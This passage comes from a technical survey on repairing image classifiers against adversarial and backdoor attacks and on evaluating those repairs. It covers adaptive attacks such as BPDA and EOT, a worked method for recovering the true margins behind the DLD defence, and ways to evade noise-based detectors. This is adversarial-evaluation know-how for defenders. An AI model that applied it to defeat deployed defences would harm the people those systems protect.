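Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen take a different approach with DefEnSyn, a tool that inserts short programs before the network's last layer. At that point, the networks in their tests represent an image by 256 to 512 numbers, or features. A program overwrites up to ten of them. One for CIFAR-10 reads

v₃ = v₁₀₀ + 3.267; v₁₃₆ = v₂ / v₅₁; v₁₂₁ = −3.761

and leaves the other features alone. The idea is that an attack changes some features much more than others, and that many features carry similar information. If an attack strongly affects one feature, the program can replace it with a value computed from a more stable one, or simply with a constant.

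The search for good programs works as follows:

1. DefEnSyn attacks the original network on 750 training images and stores the features of the clean and attacked versions.
2. It generates a million random programs with one instruction and counts how many stored images the last layer classifies correctly after each program has run.
3. For each feature, it averages the scores of the programs that used it, and it chooses features with high averages more often when it generates longer programs.
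4. It continues up to ten instructions, or stops earlier if longer programs bring little improvement.
5. It keeps the 30 best programs that overwrite different sets of features. The repaired network picks one of them at random for every image.

On CIFAR-10, this raised a WideResNet's accuracy under Square Attack at 8/255 from 60.30% to 83.55% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.06 points. On an ImageNet network at 4/255, accuracy under attack rose from 7.69% to 77.38%. The search took one to two hours on the ImageNet networks, compared with 45 to 49 hours for adversarial training.

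Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tried no white-box attack and limit their claims to black-box attackers, whom they consider more realistic for online services. Their attack was also weak, since an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 60.30% accuracy at a budget where stronger attacks leave ordinary networks near zero. The 83.55% is therefore a very loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

Experiments with DefEnSyn suggest that most of the gain comes from choosing among programs at random. On two ImageNet networks, a single program brought no gain under Square Attack, and the gain grew with the number of programs until about 20. Square Attack keeps a new patch if the margin falls, but here the margin may fall because a different program was chosen. With entirely random programs, the attack lowered accuracy even less, from 27.09% on clean images to 26.21%. The search for good programs seems mainly to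 preserve clean accuracy, which was 70.83% with DefEnSyn on the same network.

An attacker can average out this kind of randomness. A black-box attacker can submit each image several times and compare average scores, which takes more queries. A white-box attacker can average the gradients over all 30 programs with little extra computation, because the programs share every layer except the last. Until someone has tried both, DefEnSyn counts only as protection against one standard query attack.

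The results against a backdoor are easier to interpret, because the trigger doesn't depend on the network's answers. A white square in the corner of each image reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network to 15.89%. NNrepair raised this to 19.66% at best, and a single DefEnSyn program raised it to 43.06%. With 30 programs, accuracy was only 34.18%, so the random choice didn't help here.

### Scores that mislead the attacker

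The last place for a defence is after the network has classified the image. The defence can mislead query attacks such as Square Attack by returning the original label with scores that show a false margin. Because the labels don't change, clean and robust accuracy both stay the same, and every image that fooled the network still fools it. Such a defence can only make adversarial examples harder to find for attackers who rely on the scores. An attacker who has the weights can ignore it.

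One well-known version is AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers). Its linear form divides the range of margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the direction of the reported margin within each. With τ = 6, an attacker who makes progress by lowering the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2. A later form, AAA-sine, uses a wave that rises and falls within each interval, and its designers claimed that it also withstood attackers who adapt.

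Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, disproved this with a small change to Square Attack. When the attack has made no progress for a number of steps, it starts to look for higher margins instead of lower ones, and it changes direction again at the next standstill. They then proposed their own defence, DLD, which is meant to mislead the attacker in both directions. If b is the start of the interval and r the distance of the true margin from b, DLD reports one of two values:

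upper value = b + hτ + (1 − h)r

lower value = b + hτ − hr

The defence divides each interval into narrow slices and uses the upper and lower values in alternate slices. With τ = 6, h = 0.3 and the paper's slices, true margins of 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8 are reported as 4.67, 0.60, 4.53 and 0.66. An attacker who reaches 4.0 sees a margin of 0.60, and every further improvement within the interval looks worse.

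Fu and colleagues tested these defences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. The table shows the accuracy of one network, RegNet-Y:

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Changes direction at a standstill | 6.9% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |
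| Accepts half of the worse results | 32.4% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Accepts worse results less and less often | 61.5% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |

The change of direction removed most of AAA-linear's protection and about a third of AAA-sine's. DLD kept at least 66.3% in every test, which Fu and colleagues present as its worst case. But the version of the attack that produced this figure was weak even against the undefended network, which kept 61.5%, so the figure shows little about what a good attack on DLD could achieve. Fu and colleagues chose the attacks on their own defence and ran each experiment once.

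Fu and colleagues' formulas imply that an attacker who knows τ and h can tell whether a reported margin is an upper or a lower value, although they argue that the attacker can't. Within an interval, upper values always lie above b + hτ and lower values always lie below it, so the attacker can recover the true margin exactly. In the example, b + hτ is 1.8, so a reported 0.60 is a lower value and gives r = (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0, while a reported 4.53 is an upper value and gives r = (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.9. After this conversion, the standard attack can proceed as if there were no defence, and that attack left the undefended network with 3.1%. DLD's protection therefore depends on keeping τ and h secret. None of the four tested versions uses this conversion.

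Secrecy would not help against attacks that use only the predicted labels. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DLD has no effect on these attacks, because it never changes the predicted label.

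## Attacking the repaired model afresh

Attacks computed before a repair target the old classifier, so an evaluator has to compute new ones against the repaired model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, whereas supporting the claim means showing that no attack within the threat model succeeds. Nobody can try every attack, so a good result is convincing only if the tests would probably have exposed a weak model.

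### Five tests, from mild to severe

| Test | What a bad result means | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded adversarial examples | The repair missed even the known mistakes | Other adversarial examples may lie nearby |
| The same attack, rerun on the repaired model | An attacker only has to compute new gradients | The gradients may mislead this attack |
| Other attacks at the same budget | The gain depended on one attack | An attack designed for this repair may succeed |
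| An adaptive attack | The claim is false within its own threat model | Someone may find a better adaptive attack |
| Other norms and larger budgets | The robustness ends at the stated budget | Changes of other kinds may still work |

Recorded examples can make a model look far more robust than it is. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD examples made against an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. PGD run directly against the adversarially trained network succeeded 32.2% of the time. A lightly repaired network is more like its original than these two networks are like each other, so more of the recorded examples may fool it, but they would still overstate its robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that even the best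 attacks carried over from another model typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

Rerunning the attack takes little extra work because the evaluator already has the program. The new run needs at least as many steps and restarts as the old one, and the recorded examples are useful as additional starting points. Running other attacks, such as those in AutoAttack, helps check whether the repair has merely disabled one search method.

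Attacks in another norm measure how far the robustness extends to changes not covered by a claim about an L-infinity budget of 0.3, but they can't disprove that claim.

If the owner changes the repair after any of these tests, the adaptive attack has to account for the new version. Athalye and colleagues liken a final adaptive attack to a final measurement on test data.

### When gradients mislead the attack

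Gradient masking can make a repaired model pass every test that relies on gradients, even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and they distinguish three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. If a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. Numerical errors can have the same result.
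- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices. A step that helps under one choice may not help under the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur in long chains of computation. If a purifier runs 50 steps and each step halves the gradient, the final value is smaller by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, the gradient grows more than 600 million times.

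A repair that only edits weights can also mask gradients by accident. For example, it may make the class scores so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has more information.
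- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so success should reach 100%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- A larger budget doesn't bring more success, although it permits every change that the smaller budget permitted.

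The third sign appeared in a published evaluation of a classifier based on a generative model. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the classifier kept some accuracy on MNIST under its designers' attacks even at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit into a grey square.

All five signs indicate that an attack is working badly, and masking is only one possible reason. FGSM also beat PGD in John and Behmanush's tests of ordinary, undefended networks. The evaluator should therefore try more steps and other step sizes before attributing the result to masking.

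The absence of these signs proves much less than their presence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They argue that the five signs don't cover every case of masking, focusing on defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

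### Substituting a usable gradient

BPDA, the approximation that failed against DiffPure, is the standard remedy for shattered gradients. To compute the gradient, it replaces the troublesome step g with a smooth function that gives similar results. If g returns almost the same image that it received, the simplest substitute leaves the image alone:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Suppose a classifier computes the score x₁ − x₂ − 0.05, and a positive score is correct. The owner adds a step that rounds both pixels to the nearest tenth. The image (0.52, 0.38) becomes (0.5, 0.4) and scores 0.05. The gradient through the rounding is zero, so PGD stays where it started. BPDA uses the gradient of the classifier without the rounding, so it lowers the first pixel and raises the second. With steps of 0.02, the image moves to (0.50, 0.40), (0.48, 0.42) and (0.46, 0.44), and the score doesn't change.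 The fourth step reaches (0.44, 0.46), a change of 0.08 per pixel from the original image, and the classifier gets it wrong because it rounds to (0.4, 0.5) and scores −0.15.

The substitute belongs only in the gradient calculation. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the scores, the attack became completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

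Their attack on thermometer encoding uses the same method. This defence turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031, about 8/255, and 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. The designers' own results included a warning sign, because adversarial examples made against a different model lowered accuracy from 80% to 67%.

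Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual rise when they computed gradients. This attack cut accuracy from 50% to 0% without adversarial training and from 80% to 30% with it. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept accuracy at 47% without any encoding, so the encoding had made adversarial training less effective. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, and it learned to resist only that attack.

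### Averaging over randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over several runs, is the remedy for stochastic gradients. With n fresh random choices r₁, …, rₙ at every step, the estimate is

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

Suppose the true average gradient for a pixel is 1, but single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. One run gives the right sign 58% of the time, an average of 20 runs about 81%, and an average of 100 runs about 98%.

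Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) is a useful example because, like DefEnSyn, it alters activations inside the network. SAP randomly sets some neurons in each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on the size of their outputs, and scales up the rest. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Such an attack can work well on a fixed network, but with SAP it follows the gradient for one random selection of neurons, and the network then classifies the altered image using another.

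Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step. They also had to correct a numerical fault, because the defence divided by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They then counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%, so the attack doesn't depend on occasional unlucky runs.

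### Nine defences from 2018

These cases come from a survey of papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and attacked each defence within the threat model its designers had chosen. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

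PixelDefend, an early purifier, had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 under attack, but a new attack reduced it to 9%. Another defence randomly resized ImageNet pictures and padded them with zeros. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that attacking over more random choices was computationally impossible. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) reduced the accuracy to 0%. The attack on Defense-GAN, a purifier for MNIST, only partly succeeded, leaving accuracy at 55%.

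The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training, one of them Mądry and colleagues' method. This is a small sample from one conference, but it is consistent with later tests of adversarial training.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether these evaluations were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. They read each paper and its code, wrote down why the defence might fail, and built an attack based on these hypotheses. The attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen below what had been claimed, and most were no more robust than an undefended or baseline model. The designers of twelve acknowledged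 that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2, the outputs 0.90, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.10 become 0.90, 0.50, 0 and 0. If a slight change to the image raises the third output to 0.51, they become 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0. The designers intended these jumps to make the gradients useless. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they claimed 13.1% accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

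Tramèr and colleagues found several gaps in the original tests. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts. The black-box test used only examples made against a separately trained copy of the network, not attacks that query the defended network itself. When the team ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss jumped up and down and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They plotted the scores and found the reason, which was that the margin between the correct class and its closest rival stayed nearly flat and then jumped, even for changes of less than 0.1% of the pixel range.

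The attackers therefore needed a gradient that described a wider area around the image. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the gradients at 20,000 copies of the image, each with random noise of standard deviation 8/255 added, for a total of two million gradients per image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, so the defence had removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training.

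AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50% on a network with a discontinuous activation function, apparently of this same design. That was far below the claimed figure, but an evaluator who stopped there would still have overestimated the defence's robustness.

#### Matching an ordinary image's scores

Some repairs use a detector to decide when to act, and another of the thirteen cases is a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores change too much. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The detector recognised patterns left by two attacks. PGD produces mistakes with abnormally high confidence, and Carlini and Wagner's attack stops so close to the class border that noise easily changes the label.

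Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a new aim. They took an ordinary image x_t of another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

where z stands for the class scores. An image whose scores match those of an ordinary dog has an ordinary level of confidence. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. Applying EOT to the new objective lowered detection to 0%. The designers had also tried EOT, but they combined it with the usual PGD objective, which kept pushing confidence too high.

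#### What this means for an attack on a repair

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new mathematical tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had used. They check that a higher loss always means a stronger attack, because even a perfect optimiser doesn't help if it maximises the wrong quantity. They also recommend attacking the full defence where possible and concentrating on the component it depends on most. For AdvRepair, that component is the choice of patches.

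"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) concluded that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences it examined, and that adaptive attacks could not be automated. A standard package can still expose many false claims of robustness, as AutoAttack has since done. If a repair only edits the weights of an ordinary network, a full AutoAttack run without warning signs is reasonable evidence that the repair holds. A repair that adds switches, random choices or a detector needs an attack designed specifically for it.

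### Reading DeepProv's results

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) repairs a network by changing its activations, not its weights. The tool runs clean and adversarial images through the network, records which neurons are active and how strongly, and stores each run as a graph of active neurons and connections. A second network learns to distinguish the graphs of clean images from those of adversarial ones, and an attribution method then identifies the neurons that influence its decision.

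DeepProv sets neurons to zero if they are active only on adversarial images. It moves other selected neurons towards a reference value, usually their average on clean images. With a as the current output, r as the reference and α between 0 and 1, the intended correction is

new output = a − α(a − r)

The best setting was α = 1, which replaces the neuron's output a with the reference r. The correction applies only if a exceeds r by no more than β, the average difference between the neuron's outputs on clean and adversarial images. If r is 1.0 and β is 0.5, an output of 1.4 becomes 1.0, but an output of 1.6 doesn't change. DeepProv keeps a correction if it raises accuracy on adversarial images by more than it lowers accuracy on clean ones.

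The table gives the accuracy of an MNIST network with hidden layers of 350 and 50 neurons. Each repair uses examples from one attack. SPSA estimates gradients from random queries, and SIT changes blocks of the image in different ways to make examples that transfer well. The last column gives the lowest accuracy in each row.

| Repair built on | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | APGD-DLR | Square | SIT | Clean | Lowest |
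|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 5.89% | 3.50% | 4.14% | 40.56% | 38.43% | 53.33% | 97.70% | 3.50% |
| FGSM | 73.10% | 73.84% | 80.23% | 50.27% | 40.51% | 73.12% | 97.11% | 40.51% |
| PGD | 73.76% | 74.56% | 79.65% | 49.55% | 39.33% | 70.01% | 97.03% | 39.33% |
| APGD-DLR | 9.16% | 6.19% | 9.74% | 62.84% | 56.74% | 68.64% | 97.50% | 6.19% |
| SPSA | 71.21% | 72.45% | 87.54% | 25.21% | 27.56% | 65.12% | 95.89% | 25.21% |
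| Square | 9.03% | 5.90% | 10.45% | 61.68% | 58.30% | 69.41% | 97.57% | 5.90% |
| SIT | 73.15% | 56.82% | 12.16% | 53.01% | 48.23% | 78.68% | 97.01% | 12.16% |

#### The gap before the repair

The unrepaired network keeps 3.50% accuracy under PGD but 40.56% under APGD-DLR and 38.43% under Square Attack. This is odd because APGD is an improved form of PGD, and Square Attack was usually the strongest attack on MNIST in Croce and Hein's tests. Gradient masking can't explain the difference, because it would weaken PGD, which works almost perfectly here.

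The attack settings are a more likely cause. Ben Hmida and colleagues state the budget only as ε ≤ 0.3 for all attacks, so some attacks may have had a smaller budget than others. They don't report the number of steps, restarts or queries, and too short a run would also leave accuracy higher. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary MNIST network should score close to zero under both attacks. The 40% is therefore weak evidence about the network, and the repair's improvement to 63% is measured from a baseline that was too high.

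The paper also gives two different starting values for SPSA, 4.14% in one table and 13.11% in another, and its stated gain of 71.99 points is consistent with neither value.

#### Whether anyone attacked the repaired network

Ben Hmida and colleagues don't describe rerunning the attacks after the repair. If they tested on examples recorded before the repair, the high figures only show that the repair corrects examples like those it was built on.

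If DeepProv did rerun the attacks on the repaired network, the results contain two warning signs of gradient masking. After the repair built on FGSM, the network keeps 73.10% accuracy under FGSM and 73.84% under PGD, so the one-step attack does slightly better than the iterative one. Square Attack, which has no access to gradients, reduces accuracy to 40.51%, far lower than PGD does. The correction could cause this masking. While DeepProv holds a neuron at its reference value, the gradient through that neuron is zero, so it gives PGD no information that a slightly larger change would release the neuron.

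All the attacks stay within 0.3, so each failure counts against robust accuracy at that budget, and a model's robust accuracy is at most the lowest value in its row. The repair built on PGD raised accuracy under PGD by 71 points, but its robust accuracy is at most 39.33%. For the repairs built on APGD-DLR and Square Attack, the limit is about 6%. The true values may be much lower, because each limit counts only the failures under one attack, and the other attacks may fool the model on different images.

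#### How far one repair helps against other attacks

The repairs fall into groups according to which attacks they work against. A repair built on FGSM also works against PGD and SPSA, and repairs built on PGD or SPSA work against FGSM. Repairs built on APGD-DLR and Square Attack help against each other's attacks but leave the network almost defenceless against FGSM, PGD and SPSA. The SPSA repair lowers accuracy from 40.56% to 25.21% under APGD-DLR and from 38.43% to 27.56% under Square Attack. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe this pattern as partial transfer. Partial transfer adds little security, because an attacker can choose an attack from the other group.

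The corrections worked less well for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and Ben Hmida and colleagues added a detector so that DeepProv would act only on suspicious images. An attacker would then also try to get past the detector, perhaps by giving the adversarial image scores like those of an ordinary one.

Ben Hmida and colleagues have released their code and data, so an outsider could test whether the repair withstands a fresh attack. They would run the network with its corrections in place and use the unrepaired network's gradients for the backward pass, as BPDA allows. When DeepProv draws the reference value at random, the attack should average over several runs. A long Square Attack at a fixed budget of 0.3 would provide a check without gradients.

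### Changes outside the stated budget

A repair may hold within the perturbation budget it targets but fail just outside it. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training for L-infinity changes gives only limited robustness under other norms. For example, *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* found that the adversarially trained MNIST network was easier to fool with L0 attacks than an ordinary network.

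The likely reason is thresholding, in which the network treats each pixel as either ink or background. This protects well against small changes to every pixel but poorly against large changes to a few. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and every pixel starts at 0 or 1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves none of them across the cut-off, even though the change has an L2 norm of 8.4. Changing eight pixels by 0.53 each moves all eight across it, with an L2 norm of only 1.5.

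A repair can move a model's weakness from one kind of change to another. An evaluator can check for this by attacking both the original and the repaired model under L2 and L0 as well, and seeing whether the repair has lowered accuracy there. The evaluator should also measure accuracy at several perturbation budgets, and it should fall to zero as the budget grows. Tramèr and colleagues say that the lack of such measurements made masking harder to spot in k-Winners-Take-All.

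Newer attacks drop the norm altogether. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, limit the change by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Their method runs ten existing attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, and takes a weighted average of the resulting images. It passes this average to the next stage, where the attacks run again with other weights. The weights are adjusted to reduce

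1.3 · f_y(x′) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM(x, x′))

where f_y is the classifier's confidence in the correct class. The first part favours images that fool the classifier, and the second favours images that look like the original.

Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model from RobustBench, DASH succeeded in 99.77% of cases on average, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 94.43 out of 100. An earlier attack of this kind succeeded in 79.14%, with a similarity of 83.18. These results don't contradict the model's ranking, which applies to an L-infinity budget. The L-infinity attacks inside DASH may change a pixel by up to 7/255 at each stage, so two stages could change it by 14/255. SSIM is also only a rough substitute for human judgement. But the ranking gives little assurance against attacks whose only constraint is that the picture still looks the same.

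### Attacks made on other defended models

An attacker who can't see the repaired model may develop the attack on a similar one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* measures how well this works on 500 ImageNet-type images that every model in the comparison had classified correctly. The attacker had one substitute model, a perturbation budget of 4/255, and no access to the target.

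Adversarially trained classifiers withstood examples made against one another fairly well. Such examples fooled them in 5.8% of cases on average, while direct attacks succeeded in 14.2% to 42.0%.

Purifiers did much worse. The study placed eight of them, from simple blurring to DiffPure, in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. PGD examples made against the classifier alone succeeded in about 16% of cases on average. The attacker then computed gradients through a short diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, averaged those gradients over random runs, and succeeded in about 79% of cases. This attack took 2.3 minutes per image. Against DiffPure, it raised the success rate from 6.0% to 63.6%, although the attacker never used DiffPure to make the examples.

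The attacker knew the classifier behind the purifiers, which makes these figures less alarming for a wholly private system. But many owners who add a defence to an existing network downloaded that network from a public source, where attackers can get it too, so keeping the purifier secret gives them little protection.

### Partial protection against limited attackers

Designers of repairs often reply that a white-box attacker is unrealistic and that partial protection is better than none. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen make this case for DefEnSyn. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests whether defences that fail against adaptive white-box attacks might still work against weaker attackers, using nine defences and black-box attackers of varying strength who adapt to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation, not that the ideas behind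 the thirteen defences they examined are worthless.

Testing a repair against a limited attacker is reasonable if the limit is real and the test applies the same limit. Athalye and colleagues mention that one defence, which rebuilds images from small patches of clean ones, may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it rebuilds them. An online service, for example, can keep its weights private, return only labels and restrict the number of queries. A repair that withstands attacks designed for this setting is useful in practice, even if an attacker with the weights could break it.

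Other limits would not constrain a real attacker. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible threat model should give the attacker at least knowledge of the network's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to submit queries. They also reject artificial limits on computing time, because a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

Keeping a model's weights private protects it less than it may seem to. Zhang and colleagues made adversarial images on public models and sent them to commercial systems whose weights and design they didn't know. In hundreds of attempts to disguise people's identities or evade content filters, they succeeded 22% to 100% of the time, depending on the system and task. They add that a real attacker could test images privately and use only those that work.

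Recorded examples that played no part in the repair are a fair test when no attacker adapts, as with random noise or a backdoor trigger that the attacker can't replace.

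## Deciding whether to keep the repair

Higher robust accuracy alone isn't enough reason to keep a repair. The gain may come from chance or from the way the owner chose among several repairs. The repair may also have damaged the model in ways that robust accuracy doesn't measure.

### Separate images for repairing, choosing and testing

The owner needs three sets of images that don't overlap. The owner uses the repair set to build candidate repairs, such as versions that change different layers, and compares them on the selection set. The owner then measures the chosen repair on the test set, which the owner opens only once.

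On CIFAR-10, the first two sets can come from the 50,000 training images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) used 40,000 of them to update robust classifiers and the other 10,000 to choose settings, then measured the results on 2,000 test images. An owner who no longer has the training data must divide whatever labelled images remain. All altered versions of an image belong in the same set as the original, because a repair built on one version may correct the others without helping on new images.

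Settings tried by hand also count as candidates, so an owner who tries 20 settings has compared 20 candidates, even if 19 of them are never reported. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes a search by hand on 10,186 photographs of cars, with separate training, validation, repair and test data.

The owner may still strengthen the attacks after opening the test set, as long as they run the stronger attacks on both models. But if the owner changes the repair after seeing the result, the test set has become a selection set, and the revised repair needs new test images.

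### How choosing the best candidate inflates the gain

Suppose an owner tries several repairs, none of which changes the model's true robust accuracy. Each one still makes some images robust and others vulnerable, so on any given set of images some candidates seem to gain and others to lose. The best of them will usually show a gain. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use an approximation for the best result to expect from K equally good candidates:

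expected best gain ≈ σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2K))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the chance differences, and Φ⁻¹ is the same inverse function as in randomised smoothing. If a repair changes the outcome for 16% of the images, equally in both directions, σ is √(0.16/n) for n images. That is 4.0 points for 100 images and about 1.3 points for 1,000. The useless repairs would then appear to gain this much:

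| Candidates compared | Best apparent gain, 100 images | Best apparent gain, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 6.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 8.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 10.3 points | 3.3 points |

The formula assumes the candidates' chance differences are independent. Repairs of the same network tend to succeed and fail on the same images, so the real inflation is usually smaller than the formula predicts. McLatchie and Vehtari developed their method for a different measure of prediction quality. In their simulations, the formula closely matched the average best score when no model was truly better than the others. They also found that the chosen model could be nearly as good as the best one available even though its score was much too high. An owner can therefore keep the chosen repair, but needs new images to measure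 how much it improves the classifier.

NNrepair's best MNIST result was chosen from up to 32 combinations of settings, compared on 10,000 test images. If each repair changed the outcome for 16% of the images, the best of 32 useless repairs would seem to gain about 0.9 points, so selection can't explain the gain of 10.40 points. Selection could explain a gain as small as the 0.34 points reported for CIFAR-10, because the best of 32 useless repairs would seem to gain about 0.3 points even if each changed the outcome for only 2% of the images.

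### Comparing the models image by image

The comparison uses the per-image attack records of both models. Suppose the results for 1,000 test images are:

| | Robust after the repair | Vulnerable after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Robust before | 250 | 50 |
| Vulnerable before | 110 | 590 |

Robust accuracy has risen from 30.0% to 36.0%. Only the 160 images whose outcome changed affect the difference. With b images gained, c images lost and n images in all, the gain and its approximate 95% interval are

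(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For b = 110 and c = 50, this gives 6.0 points ± 2.5, so the true gain probably lies between 3.5 and 8.5 points. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate sets of images would widen the interval to ± 4.1 points, because that calculation ignores how often the models agree.

With 100 images and the same proportions, the repair gains 11 images and loses 5. The net gain is 6 ± 7.8 points, or between −1.8 and 13.8, so the owner can't distinguish it from zero. Counting the changes directly leads to the same conclusion, because if gains and losses were equally likely, 16 changes would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 5 about 21% of the time.

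The table also includes two rates that *RepTran* (2026) defines for ordinary mistakes. The repair rate is the share of failures that the repair corrects, here 110 of 700 (15.7%). The break rate is the share of correct results that the repair makes wrong, here 50 of 300 (16.7%). In this example, the repair is slightly more likely to make a robust image vulnerable than to make a vulnerable image robust, and it shows a net gain only because more images were vulnerable at the start.

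A small net gain in accuracy under attack can result from much larger gains and losses on individual images. Angioni and colleagues ran a separate APGD attack with the DLR loss against each of seven robust CIFAR-10 models. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the images lost their robustness. In one case, accuracy under attack rose from 58.45% to 59.35%, but 6.30% of the images became vulnerable. At those rates, in a set of 2,000 images, 144 would become robust and 126 would become vulnerable, a net gain of 0.9 ± 1.6 points. These models differed in design and training, so a repair that edits a few weights would probably change fewer outcomes.

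The interval accounts only for random variation in which test images were picked. If the repair method involves randomness, running it again may produce a better or worse model. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) therefore ran each randomized method three times and averaged the results.

### Classes that lose while the average holds

Overall accuracy can stay almost the same while one class gets much worse. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured this after repairs that remove backdoors. Their measure for each class is

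class loss = max(0, accuracy before the repair − accuracy after it)

A 50-point drop in accuracy on one of 100 equally sized classes lowers overall accuracy by only half a point, and gains in other classes can cancel even that.

They planted three kinds of trigger in networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, then applied six repair methods. From the versions that cut the attack's success rate to 10% or less, they chose the one with the highest clean accuracy. They looked at single classes only after making this choice. The results include:

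| Dataset | Repair method | Trigger | Change in overall clean accuracy | Loss in the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ANP | BadNet | −1.91 points | 52.00 points |
| CIFAR-100 | D3 | Input-Aware | +0.72 points | 25.00 points |
| Traffic signs | I-BAU | Input-Aware | +0.69 points | 25.19 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ANP | BadNet | −1.20 points | 15.53 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | WaNet | +0.93 points | 0.75 points |

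Chance explains some of the smaller losses in the study. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the worst of its 100 classes will look bad even after a harmless repair. If a repair changed the outcome for 20% of the images, with gains and losses equally likely, the formula for the best of K candidates would put the worst apparent loss at about 11.5 points. Losses of 25 and 52 points are far larger than that.

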